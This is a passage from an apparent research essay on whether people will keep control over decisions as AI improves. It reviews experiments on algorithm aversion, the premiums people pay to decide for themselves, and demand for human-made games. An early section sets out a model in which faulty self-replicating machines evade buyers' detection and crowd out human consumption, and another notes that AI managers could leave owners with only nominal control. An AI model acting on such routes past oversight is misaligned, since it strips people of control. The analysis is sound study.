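Now suppose buyers can only measure how many copies a machine makes, with errors of up to 0.1 in either direction that get steadily rarer toward that limit. Normal machines can then show readings of up to 1.1, so buyers suspect only machines with higher readings. A machine that makes 1.01 copies will show such a reading 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers then scrap all its copies, it leaves about 1.005 copies on average, and machines of this kind double in number about every 140 generations. A machine that makes 1.02 copies shows a suspicious reading about 2% of the time, which is just enough to stop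 machines of that kind from spreading.

More precise measurement doesn't help, because smaller faults can still go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers can see the software's behavior perfectly, the only stable outcome is one where machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Consumers in this model own all the companies and all the electricity, but this earns them nothing because the companies make no profit and the price of electricity falls to zero.

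The result rests on strong assumptions. In the model, nobody can correct the software, and no government can inspect or ban machines. The proof also requires errors near the limit to be extremely rare. If they were as common as small errors, sufficiently precise measurement could stop the faulty machines. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests that costs might rise as machines multiply, which would slow them down, and that people might have better contracts for dealing with machines than the model allows.

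Human foresight may matter even more. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the general argument that natural selection will favor selfish AI, points out that people can select for docility and obedience. Even ruthless competition between companies needn't favor selfish systems if customers want obedient ones. The reply accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. So the model is best read as a warning against relying on prices alone to preserve human control.

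### How people might keep control anyway

The redistribution that Ozimek proposes would let people keep spending on music lessons or human-run banks even if nobody needed their work. Governments could pay for it by taxing the owners of machines. In an earlier essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Their conclusion assumes that automation is complete, that the world is stable enough for families to keep their fortunes, and that rich people don't become far more generous.

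Kulveit and colleagues agree that redistribution could let people share in economic growth. But they warn that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed their taxes, labor and military service. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen. If so, voters would be in a much stronger position to win a redistributive tax before automation than after it.

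Ownership could give people more security than a yearly payment would. If every household held a good-sized stake in the companies that own the machines, a falling labor share would only shift people's income from wages to dividends. They would also have votes. Shareholders today can dismiss a chief executive without knowing how to run the company, and they might be able to replace an AI manager in the same way.

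However, many households own few shares, and Trammell and Patel observe that the returns from fast-growing companies, especially AI startups, increasingly go to private investors. Ownership also depends on a government that protects property. And shareholders who learn about their company only through its AI manager's reports may have little more than nominal control. They would be much like the consumers in Ely and Szentes's model, who own everything but can't tell what their machines are doing.

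The last reply is that some people will always want a human because that person is human. Trammell calls this an identity moat and grants in the Forethought essay that it may hold. He can imagine that no amount of money spent on AI would produce entertainment people prefer to the footballer Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

Still, Trammell thinks the moat is probably weak, because other products have identities too. Some people will always want the original Coca-Cola, and the company can limit how much it makes to keep the price up. Yet its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as rivals kept inventing new drinks. The comparison may be unfair, since switching sodas is a much smaller change than replacing a friend or a teacher with a machine. Trammell says labor has been the main exception to this pattern, though he attributes that to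 human abilities that machines have lacked until now.

People's preferences seem to protect human control best where people want to decide for themselves, because a machine can't make a person's own choice for them, however capable it is. But a saver who chooses her own investments gives up higher returns and free evenings to do so, and both sacrifices grow as machines improve.

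## The view that people mainly want good decisions, whoever makes them

The hopeful and pessimistic views both assume that many people would rather have a human decide. Skeptics think this preference mostly reflects a belief about who does the job better. A bank customer who asks for a human loan officer may expect the officer to understand her finances better than the software. If she learns that the software makes fewer mistakes, she will switch without feeling that she has given anything up.

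If the skeptics are right, people will hand over each decision as soon as they trust a machine to make it. Human control would then last only as long as machines made worse decisions than humans, or people thought they did.

### Telling a belief from a taste

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a model that separates doubts about a machine's ability from a dislike of using it. A person judges a piece of work, such as an answer to a question, after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. She has an opinion of how good each usually is, and she can also look at the work itself. The gap between her rating of the human's work and her rating of identical work by the algorithm is:

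aversion = w(μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

Here μH and μA are how good she expects the human's and the algorithm's work to be, and cH and cA are how much she dislikes taking work from each. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much she relies on her earlier opinion. It equals τq/(τq + τη), where τq measures how certain she is of that opinion and τη measures how clearly she can see the quality of the work.

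Suppose she expects human answers to deserve 8 points and an algorithm's answers 4, and takes off another point because she dislikes algorithms. If she can barely judge the answer and w is 0.75, the gap is 4 points. If she can judge it fairly well and w is 0.25, the gap is 2 points. If she can see exactly how good the answer is, w is 0 and the gap is 1 point, which comes entirely from her dislike.

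So if the skeptics are right, the gap between people's ratings of humans and algorithms should almost vanish when people know how well the algorithm performs. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because someone who dislikes algorithms but thinks they are cleverer than people might rate both the same.

### Early experiments on mistakes and personal matters

A 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion." Participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even though they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

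This finding supports the skeptics' view more than its name suggests. People avoided the model only after seeing it make mistakes, so they did not dislike algorithms as such. They were responding to evidence about the model's ability, although they weighed that evidence badly.

In 2020, Dietvorst and Bharti proposed another reason why people might choose a worse human forecaster. A big mistake doesn't feel much worse than a medium one, so people may gamble on a forecaster who is sometimes almost perfect. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 10, while a human is exactly right half the time and misses by 24 the other half. The human's average miss is larger, at 12, but if a miss of 24 feels only one and a half times as bad as a miss of 10, the human is more appealing. People who reason like this aren't attached to human forecasters, so they should switch once an algorithm is often almost perfect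 too.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite of aversion in 2019. They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight or a song's place in the charts, then let them revise their estimates after seeing advice. People moved further toward the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, although experienced professionals relied on algorithms less than laypeople did. The two papers are compatible, because participants in this study didn't see the algorithm make mistakes. They could also ignore the advice, so they gave up no control by listening to it.

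Other researchers at the time found exceptions that seemed more fundamental. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reported that people trusted algorithms less with subjective tasks, such as recommending jokes, than with objective ones, such as buying stocks. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that patients resisted medical AI because they worried it would overlook what was unique about them. Bigman and Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions.

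Skeptics can explain the first two objections as beliefs about competence. A patient who thinks software will treat her as an average case expects worse care. In a 2020 commentary on the medical study, Pezzo and Beckstead argued that patients do prefer an AI if it is better than the human provider. The moral objection is harder to explain this way, since someone may think a machine should not make a decision no matter how well it would decide.

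### What hundreds of experiments add up to

In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined these studies with hundreds of others, pooling 440 results from 76,142 people. They measured each result as Cohen's d, the gap between people's average responses to AI and to humans, divided by how widely individual responses typically vary. A negative number means people favored the human.

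The average was −0.21. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means a random rating of the human would be higher than a random rating of the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. But results varied so much that the researchers would expect a new result to fall anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78.

Most of the results came without information about how well the AI performed. The rest partly support the skeptics. *Descriptive Statistics*, the full output of the analysis, gives an average of −0.53 for AI that performed worse than the human, −0.23 for AI that performed equally well, and −0.11 for AI that performed better. Performance clearly matters, but people who only wanted good decisions would favor a better machine, and on average these participants didn't. The −0.11 figure comes from only 35 results, so the true average could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.1.

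Comparing AI with human experts and non-experts gives the skeptics more support. The average was −0.27 when the alternative to AI was a human expert, but 0.01 when it was a human without expertise. Someone who valued human judgment for its own sake would presumably prefer a non-expert to AI too.

Opinions of AI have also improved. In studies from before 2010, people judged AI to be much less competent than humans (−0.51), but in studies published since 2020, they judged the two about equal (0.02). Their behavior also shifted toward AI, from −0.71 to −0.19, but still favored humans. The remaining gap might reflect a preference for humans regardless of competence, though the two averages come from different sets of results and the newer studies may have covered different tasks.

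The old exceptions look weaker in the pooled results. The averages for subjective and objective tasks were −0.26 and −0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Health care, at −0.19, was no worse than the overall average. People were more reluctant to accept AI in law and public safety (−0.45) and in social welfare (−0.40). In both fields, an authority often makes decisions about people who can't go elsewhere, so these may be the areas where the moral limits described earlier apply.

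Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, also propose a reason why results vary so much, which is that people favor AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. To test this, they pooled 442 results from 82,078 people and had coders rate each kind of decision on both points. People favored AI when both conditions held (average effect size 0.27) and favored humans otherwise (−0.50).

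The table uses figures that Qin and colleagues calculated after removing eight outliers.

| Coders rated AI more capable | Coders thought the task needed personal treatment | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 |
| No | No | −0.47 |

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example of the first row. It gives skin cancer diagnosis and film recommendations as tasks where people resist AI that is at least as good as a human.

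The second row seems to count against the skeptics, because people turned down AI that the coders had judged more capable. But the participants may have disagreed with the coders. A patient with an unusual medical history might accept that software diagnoses most people better than doctors do and still doubt that it will do so for her. If that is why she refuses it, she should change her mind once software takes her history into account as well as a doctor does.

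People also differ on whether a task needs personal treatment. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see ranking résumés as an impersonal chore, while applicants feel that their applications are very personal. The recruiter's employer decides whether to use software for the ranking, so the applicants' objections may have little effect.

Zehnle and colleagues found that people disliked robots far more than other AI (−0.83), though they had only 13 results for robots. But Qin and colleagues found that people favored AI more strongly when it was a physical robot, so the finer breakdowns deserve some caution. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which covered more than 119,000 people, concluded that there is "a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI."

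### Choosing who handles the money

Investing is a useful test because most people agree on what a good result is, and researchers can let participants keep the profits. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues describe two such earlier experiments in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (2026). In Germann and Merkle's experiment, participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between a human fund manager and an algorithm. Holzmeister and colleagues found that people were more willing to delegate their investments to an algorithm than to a human expert, even when the expert's pay aligned her interests with her client's. Those who delegated would pay about the same for either, but the researchers didn't ask people who insisted on investing for themselves what they would pay.

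Hanaki and colleagues measured how much people would bid for advice. Participants looked at ten charts, each showing a year of prices for an unnamed American stock, and forecast the price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and participants lost one point for each percentage point of error. They then bid up to 10 points per question for advice before forecasting again. The advice on offer came from a machine-learning algorithm for some participants, professional analysts for others, and students for the rest.

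Participants bid most for the algorithm's advice and least for the students'. They relied on the algorithm as heavily as on the analysts, although its forecasts were the worst of the three. On average, the advice cost them more than it earned them. In a second experiment, the researchers gave more frequent and detailed feedback, but people kept overpaying, especially for the algorithm. They considered whether the advice improved their forecasts but largely ignored whether the improvement was worth the price.

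This supports the skeptics' claim that people will pay for whatever they think is competent. But it also shows that people can overestimate the machine's competence and may not learn from experience. If they choose whoever or whatever seems most competent, they could hand decisions to machines before the machines are actually better.

Participants in that experiment still made the final forecast themselves. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) tested whether people cared about keeping the final say. They asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each offered an estimated profit of 3% or 21%, and either invested the money automatically or waited for the participant's approval. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

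The average was 3.75, close enough to the midpoint of 4 that the difference could be chance. It rose from 2.57 to 4.97 when the algorithm offered the higher profit, but only from 3.49 to 3.99 when participants had the final say over it.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 210 people and gave each £1 to invest. Profit mattered about as much as before, but having the final say no longer made a significant difference. This is what skeptics would predict. However, the stakes were tiny, and a 21% return is much higher than 3%. People might give up control of £1 to gain an extra 18 pence and still insist on approving decisions about their pensions.

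### Letting an algorithm divide the earnings

Unlike these investors, who were choosing someone to act for them, the man with the pension request was the subject of the provider's decision. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) studied a decision of this kind. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle. The researchers paired them up, showed them what each had earned, and asked whether an algorithm or a person with no stake in the outcome should redistribute the tokens between them. There was no correct way to divide the tokens, since people disagree about whether luck, effort and talent should be rewarded.

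The 192 participants each made six of these choices and picked the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to want an algorithm mainly when a human might be biased. To test this, they told some participants that the human would know which of two paintings each of them preferred, which can lead people to favor those who share their taste. This made almost no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm.

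Most participants chose the algorithm, but after seeing the results, participants on average rated the humans' decisions about a quarter of a point higher on 7-point scales of satisfaction and fairness. The researchers adjusted for how many tokens each person had gained or lost and for the algorithm's inconsistency, since 13% of its decisions followed no single principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. The difference was small, and for fairness it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included people who hadn't been able to choose the decider.

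Participants may also have chosen the algorithm because it reflected the views of many people. Chugunova and Luhan had built it from a survey of 506 people and told participants that it followed the views of several hundred. If 76% of those surveyed let people keep what they had earned by effort, the algorithm did so with a 76% probability. So participants were partly choosing between the views of a crowd and those of one stranger. The stranger saw only the participants' tokens and never heard from them. The man with the pension request wants a human who can listen to him, and the experiment didn't offer that.

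### Tests with chatbots

Most of this evidence concerns simpler systems than the ones people use now. The articles that Qin and colleagues pooled appeared between 2000 and 2022, and Zehnle and colleagues' collection ends in 2023. Hanaki and colleagues cite newer work on AI-generated financial advice. In it, Yang and colleagues found that customers were more likely to follow advice from a human and an AI working together than from an AI alone, particularly for risky investments.

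Antoniou tested the model of beliefs and tastes with chatbots in March 2025. The 349 British participants read answers to five economics questions and earned 50 pence each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The researcher told one group that economists had given the answers, told another that AI chatbots had, and told a third nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers. Half the participants got questions with a clear mathematical solution, and the other half got policy questions that called for more judgment.

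People were about as likely to accept an answer from a chatbot as from an economist, for both kinds of question. This suggests that they no longer assumed economists knew better. But each group had fewer than 70 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap as small as the average in Zehnle and colleagues' results. It was also poorly suited to detecting a preference for humans, because a participant who disliked chatbots would still earn money by accepting an answer she thought was right.

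Antoniou also cites an experiment by Buchanan and Hickman that found people were equally skeptical of human and AI writers when they knew who had written a text. Both experiments tested whether people believe what a chatbot writes, which is very different from whether they would let it choose their pension fund.

### People who still want a human

Some people favor a human even when the machine is just as good. The broadest evidence is the average of −0.23 for equally good AI, though some participants may not have believed the AI was equally good. In an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, people became more willing to rely on an algorithm after learning how well it performed, but still used it less than they should have.

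Customers who know less about a machine's ability may react more strongly to it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as well as professional salespeople. Customers bought less once they learned that it was a machine. They had no way of knowing that it was as good as a human, so the drop could reflect doubts about its ability as much as a dislike of machines.

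People also care how much an AI does on its own. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and only −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. People may want to catch the machine's mistakes, which would also explain why they accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust it. They might also want to make the decision themselves.

Schaap and Bosse's last experiment helps separate a preference for humans over algorithms from a preference for making the decision oneself. They asked 210 people to imagine that a human expert or an algorithm would match them with a romantic partner. Each was either 75% or 95% accurate, and each either made the decision outright or left it to the participant. Participants leaned slightly toward the human, averaging 3.5 on the same 7-point scale (d = −0.23). The human and the algorithm offered the better terms equally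 often, so differences in accuracy or control can't explain this preference.

This time, participants cared more about having the final say than about accuracy. When the human and the algorithm gave them the same amount of control, the average rating was about 3.1, a mild preference for the human. When only the algorithm gave them the final say, the average moved toward the algorithm, to 5.55. Choosing for themselves mattered much more to them than whether the matchmaker was human.

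## How much people pay to decide for themselves

The people who imagined choosing a matchmaker gave up nothing by asking for the final say. In several other experiments, people who kept a decision expected to earn less by doing so, which let researchers see how much they valued control. If people knowingly accept a worse result to decide for themselves, they want something besides a good result.

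### Betting on oneself

In the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues, participants chose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer correctly. Based on their own estimates of who would be right, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings in 56.4% of the choices. They bet on themselves in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings from the bets to do so.

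The true gap may be smaller. In their 2012 draft, Owens and colleagues reported that participants who had made estimates bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, while their estimates justified doing so 56.3% of the time. The draft also reports the 64.9% figure, but for the 22 people who chose without making estimates, so the larger gap may partly reflect their overconfidence. By the draft's figures, overconfidence accounted for about two-thirds of people's tendency to favor themselves, and the wish for control accounted for the other third.

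Participants paid for control mostly when it cost them little. When they estimated that the two bets' chances of winning were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, though by their own estimates this was the better bet only 53.8% of the time. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, a gap worth more than $4 on a $20 bet, they almost always chose the better bet.

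The researchers priced each participant's control by estimating how much better her partner's chances had to be before she bet on him instead of herself. Suppose she bet on herself when the chances were equal and on her partner when his were 20 percentage points better. Her switching point lies somewhere in between. The researchers could take the middle, ten points, and conclude that she would give up $2 to keep control, or they could say that she never clearly paid anything and count her premium as zero. Among participants whose choices were consistent, the average premium was $1.19 under the first rule and $0.62 under the second, or about 15% and 8% of the roughly $8 that the bets earned on average. Under the second rule, 45 of 69 participants had no premium, 18 would pay about $3 on average, and six would pay to avoid control.

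To test whether the premium arose because participants knew less about their partners than about themselves, the researchers gave some of them much more information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had answered the question correctly. Individual premiums didn't shrink, averaging $0.82 in the least informed group and $1.55 in the best informed one, though both groups were small. When the researchers pooled the best-informed group's choices, the premium almost disappeared, but this was largely because a few people kept betting on their partners at a cost.

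The experiment could also have missed part of the premium. To reward honest estimates, the researchers paid some participants either for a correct answer or with a lottery ticket, and a higher estimate made it more likely that their own answer would count. People who dislike leaving their pay to a lottery have a reason to exaggerate their chances of answering correctly. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that people overstated their chances by 18% because of such concerns about control. An exaggerated estimate makes betting on oneself appear to maximize expected earnings when it actually reduces them.

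Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) followed the same procedure with a different task and again found that people preferred to rely on their own solution even when they thought their partner's was more likely to be right.

### What happens when the stakes double

Bartling and colleagues used ten versions of their game about delegating a project. In one, a successful project earned the principal 220 points if she ran it her way and 190 if the agent ran it his way, and a failed one earned her 100. Whoever was in charge chose the project's chance of success and paid for it, and each extra percentage point cost more than the last.

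A principal who cared only about her expected earnings would buy a 60% chance of success for 36 points and earn 136 points on average after that cost. She would earn the same average by delegating to an agent who chose a 40% chance, because the agent would pay for that chance. So she should delegate to any agent who chose at least 40%. If she delegated only to agents who chose at least 60%, she could lose almost 18 points by keeping control.

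A principal might also have held out because she disliked risk or cared about the agent's earnings, so the researchers relied on the prices she later put on the two gambles. On average, principals valued the gamble from delegating 16.7% more than the one from keeping control. This premium was positive for 83% of the 69 principals. Comparing the gambles' expected earnings instead gives a gap of only 7.1%, so the size of the premium depends a good deal on the method.

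Principals valued control more when their interests were close to the agent's than when the two wanted different things. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) suggests that fairness may be part of the reason, since a principal who keeps control in a conflict has to choose between her own preferred option and the agent's. Bartling and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens in which principals chose to control agents whose interests matched their own perfectly. If people feel the same way about machines, they would still want to decide for themselves even if an AI system reliably pursued their goals.

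Korting modeled her own experiment on contracts that pay households to let an electricity company switch off their air conditioners when supplies run short. In 32 programs of this kind, an average of 9.4% of households took part. Distrust of the company may partly explain why so few joined, so Korting tested whether people would still pay to keep control when there was no agent to distrust.

Her participants earned $1 for each word they found in a grid of letters, and would pay $2.66 on average to have 60 seconds for this instead of 30. Korting then described a gamble with an 80% chance that they could buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20% chance that they couldn't buy it at all. They named the highest fixed price they would accept to avoid the gamble. For someone who values the extra time at $2.66, being unable to buy it is as bad as having to pay $2.66 for it. If she is neutral about risk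 and has no special feelings about control, she should therefore name:

0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53

After adjusting for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, Korting found that participants named prices $0.29, or 17%, higher than this reasoning predicts. But they also overpaid by 8% to avoid a similar gamble that always left them free to buy the time, so the part that reflects control might be only 9%. The result comes from 180 students, after Korting excluded 137 people for reasons such as rushing, failing attention checks or giving inconsistent answers.

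When Korting doubled both the pay per word and the lower price of the extra time, the premium rose from $0.29 to $0.59. Bartling and colleagues also found that principals valued control about twice as much when all the amounts were doubled. So the premium behaves more like a percentage than a fixed fee. If this held for much larger sums, someone who would give up $15 to control a choice worth $100 might give up $1,500 to control one worth $10,000.

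This would make the premium important outside the laboratory, but results from a few dollars may not hold for much larger amounts. Raising the stakes is also different from raising the price of control. In the quiz experiment, the prize was always $20, and people gave up control once their partner's advantage was large enough.

### Keeping a choice from an algorithm

These participants would have lost control to another person or to chance. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested whether people would also pay to choose for themselves instead of letting an algorithm choose. In each of 120 rounds, participants saw two colored shapes, one of which would win. After seeing how often the algorithm was right and what it charged, they either picked a shape themselves or let it pick. The winning shape was random, so participants who picked for themselves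 could only guess. In rounds with a £10 prize, they could expect to win £5 on average.

Participants delegated about 29% of the choices to the algorithm, though they would have earned the most by delegating half. On average, they were equally willing to choose or delegate when the algorithm offered an expected £8.15, so they would give up £3.15 in expected earnings to guess themselves. In rounds where a wrong choice lost them £10, they would give up £4.18.

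An illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance outcomes, explains part of this. Participants thought they chose correctly 57% of the time. Owens and colleagues distinguish this illusion from a preference for control, since a person who only wants to win should stop choosing once she learns she is guessing. But after Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues adjusted for each participant's beliefs, the premium was still £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they were delegating, which suggests they knew keeping control was costing them money.

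In an experiment described in *The Intrinsic Value of Control*, an earlier draft (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016), participants had to decide whether to delegate before they saw the shapes. Someone who thinks she is right 57% of the time overall therefore couldn't keep control because of a strong hunch about a particular pair. Participants would still give up £2.54 for gains and £2.86 for losses to decide for themselves. In a second experiment, where they saw the shapes first, the figures were £3.22 and £2.67.

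In both earlier experiments, the researchers told participants that the advisers were other people. The premiums were about the same size as the later ones for algorithms, so the premium seems to carry over from human advisers to machines. But this compares separate groups, two of which had only about 25 people each. A fair test would randomly assign people to a human or an algorithm with the same record. The algorithms also only picked shapes. People might more readily accept an AI agent that knows their tastes and explains its choices, or they might guard their decisions against it more carefully.

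The amounts also sound larger than they were. The researchers drew ten rounds at random and paid participants the average result, so giving up £2.50 in one round reduced a person's expected pay by only about two pence. Over the whole experiment, keeping control cost the average participant about 70 pence. In theory, people should treat each round as if it counted in full, but they may be more willing to choose for themselves when it costs them so little.

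Choosing a shape also takes a moment and causes little worry. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* points to evidence that people often find choice undesirable, and argues that people who are ineffective at making decisions give up their freedom of choice, even to coercive leaders, in return for economic security. Choosing a pension fund is closer to that situation, and some savers would happily pay someone else to do it.

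### The power to change a forecast or a price

Most of these experiments gave people either full control over a choice or none. In practice, people can often let software do the work and keep some power to change the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task. Their 280 participants forecast how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on things like the weather and time of day, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Before starting, some chose between using a model's forecasts unchanged and forecasting alone, and 51.1% chose the model. Among others, who were allowed to adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 50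 bikes, 73.9% chose the model.

The researchers also tested whether people would accept the model more readily if they understood it. They showed half the participants charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the forecast. Among those who had to choose, 63.9% of the people who saw the charts used the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts, but being able to make changes mattered more.

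Participants who could change the forecasts as much as they liked missed by 100 bikes on average, while the model alone missed by about 80, so their changes probably made the forecasts worse overall. But 68 participants beat the model, and all but one of them could see its forecasts. Some people may have wanted to make changes because they expected to improve the forecasts, and the experiment can't distinguish them from people who just liked having a say. A change of 50 bikes also wasn't trivial when average demand was 190.

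*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) found that the power to override an algorithm had a large effect on the outcome. Participants played rival firms selling the same product to 60 computerized customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. Some participants could let an algorithm set all their prices for a whole game. Others could only get recommendations from it, which they were free to override in each round. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and the version, and adoption was higher when they could override it.

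The algorithm had learned to keep prices high. If both firms charged 4, each sold to 30 customers and earned 120. A firm that cut its price to 3 could win all 60 customers and earn 180, but the algorithm would respond by charging 1 in the next round. If the firm then charged 1 as well, both earned 30. Cutting the price therefore earned the firm 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for keeping it at 4.

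Even so, participants often overrode the recommended prices and undercut the algorithm, which drove prices down and discouraged people from using the algorithm. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in a group without access. The power to override gave participants real control, because using it changed what everyone earned. They may have wanted it for strategic reasons, though, since a firm that can change its price at any time can try to outwit its rival. Adoption of the algorithm also fell over time with or without the power to override, so offering control didn't guarantee that people would keep using it.

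### When a little control is enough

If people will accept automation in exchange for a small say, companies can satisfy them without giving them much control. Suppose a saver values choosing her own funds at $100 a year, apart from the returns. Her provider wants an algorithm to choose instead, but can add a screen where she taps "approve" on each of the algorithm's plans. The screen costs the provider almost nothing and doesn't change her returns. If tapping the button gives her $80 worth of the same satisfaction, she will keep real control only while it costs her less than $20 a year.

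| Yearly cost of choosing her own funds | What she does if the alternative is full automation | What she does if she can also have the button |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Chooses her own funds | Chooses her own funds |
| $50 | Chooses her own funds | Taps "approve" |
| $150 | Lets the algorithm choose | Taps "approve" |

She values control equally in both columns. But at $50 that is no longer enough to keep her in control of the money, because the button has become a cheap substitute. A study could correctly find that she values control at $100 and still badly overestimate how long she would keep control.

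It is unclear how good a substitute the button is. Korting found a hint that people value options they don't expect to use. She asked participants to imagine two gambles. One carried a 20% chance that they couldn't buy the extra time, and the other a 20% chance that its price would rise to two cents more than they had said it was worth to them. They had no reason to buy at that price, so both gambles should have led to the same result. Yet 70% preferred the one that still let them buy, and some said they liked having more options or that it felt less risky.

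The paid choices in Korting's study suggest that this has limits. People valued the option when the higher price was close to what they would pay, but the extra value soon disappeared as the price rose further. They could apparently tell when an option was useless, so they might not value a button that visibly did nothing either.

A real approval screen is harder to judge than a price. The saver can see that she is free to refuse a plan, but she may not know which funds the algorithm left out or how it would respond if she refused. In the bike experiment, people cared about being able to change the forecasts, but understanding them made little difference to whether they used the model. If savers are similar, a provider has good reason to let them refuse a plan, but little reason to give them the information they would need to decide well.

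Real control can also become nominal over time. Normann and colleagues mention a large online retailer where algorithms set the prices by default and people can change them. A manager who checks 20 prices a day has real control over them. If her employer later gives her 20,000 a day, she still has the right to change any of them, but she can check hardly any.

A power that people rarely use can still be worth having. A manager who overrides one price in a thousand may catch the mistake that would have ruined the company. But she has to notice the mistake in time and know enough to correct it, and wanting a say doesn't ensure that she will.

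People who want control to get better results have a reason to check that they really have it. A saver who suspects her provider of pushing its own products will soon find out whether the app lets her buy a competitor's fund. Someone who simply enjoys deciding may never check. That preference could last long after machines make better decisions than people do, but it may also be the easiest to satisfy with a button that gives no real control.

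## How much more people pay for what humans make

The people discussed so far paid to make a decision themselves. People who buy a painting or a computer game leave the creative decisions to the maker, but they can still pay more for one that a human designed. If enough buyers do this, companies have a commercial reason to keep humans in charge of design even when AI could do it more cheaply.

### A market for computer games

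Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market to test this. In their first study, 296 Americans each designed three computer games with an AI coding agent. They started each one from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks or a paddle and ball, and sent the agent three rounds of instructions to improve it. For other games, an AI model wrote a single message about how to make the plain game more creative and fun, and the same coding agent carried it out. AI did the coding in both cases, but the design ideas came from either a person or a model.

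The participants then acted as customers. Each tried a redesigned game and the plain version, then bid up to $1, against a random price, to play the redesigned one for at least a minute. Only some of them knew whether a person or an AI had designed each game.

On average, customers would pay $0.37 for a game that an amateur had designed and $0.47 for one that AI had designed alone, although the AI couldn't test or revise its games. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals. A new group of 549 customers still preferred the AI's games, though by a smaller margin, and rated them as more fun, polished and creative. Even the best human designers didn't beat the AI's best games. Before reading the AI's ideas, the amateurs expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals expected 17 cents more.

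Customers showed no clear sign of valuing human design for its own sake. If they had, the AI's advantage should have shrunk when they knew who had designed each game. Across both groups of customers, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the humans' games when customers didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customers who didn't know couldn't guess, giving the AI's games a 59% chance of having a human designer and the humans' games 58%. When asked, informed customers in the second group correctly identified the designer 93% of the time, so they hadn't simply overlooked the label.

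The published figures are still consistent with a human-made premium of up to roughly 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the average price. In the first study alone, the AI's advantage fell from 11.8 cents to 7.5 cents when a label told customers who the designer was. That drop could also be chance. Even if it wasn't, the label lowered what customers would pay for both kinds of game, by about 3 cents for human-made games and about 8 cents for the AI's.

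The label may also have been weak because it said the human designer had worked with an AI. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people were biased against art with an AI label even when the AI had only helped a human artist. Customers who would pay extra for a game made without any AI were not offered one.

Even so, this market tested an arrangement many optimists expect to last, in which a person directs the work and AI carries it out. Customers wouldn't pay noticeably more for it. But the games cost less than a dollar and customers played them for about a minute, so people might care more about who wrote a novel they spend weeks reading. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether their findings extend to music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money.

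### Wanting what others can't have

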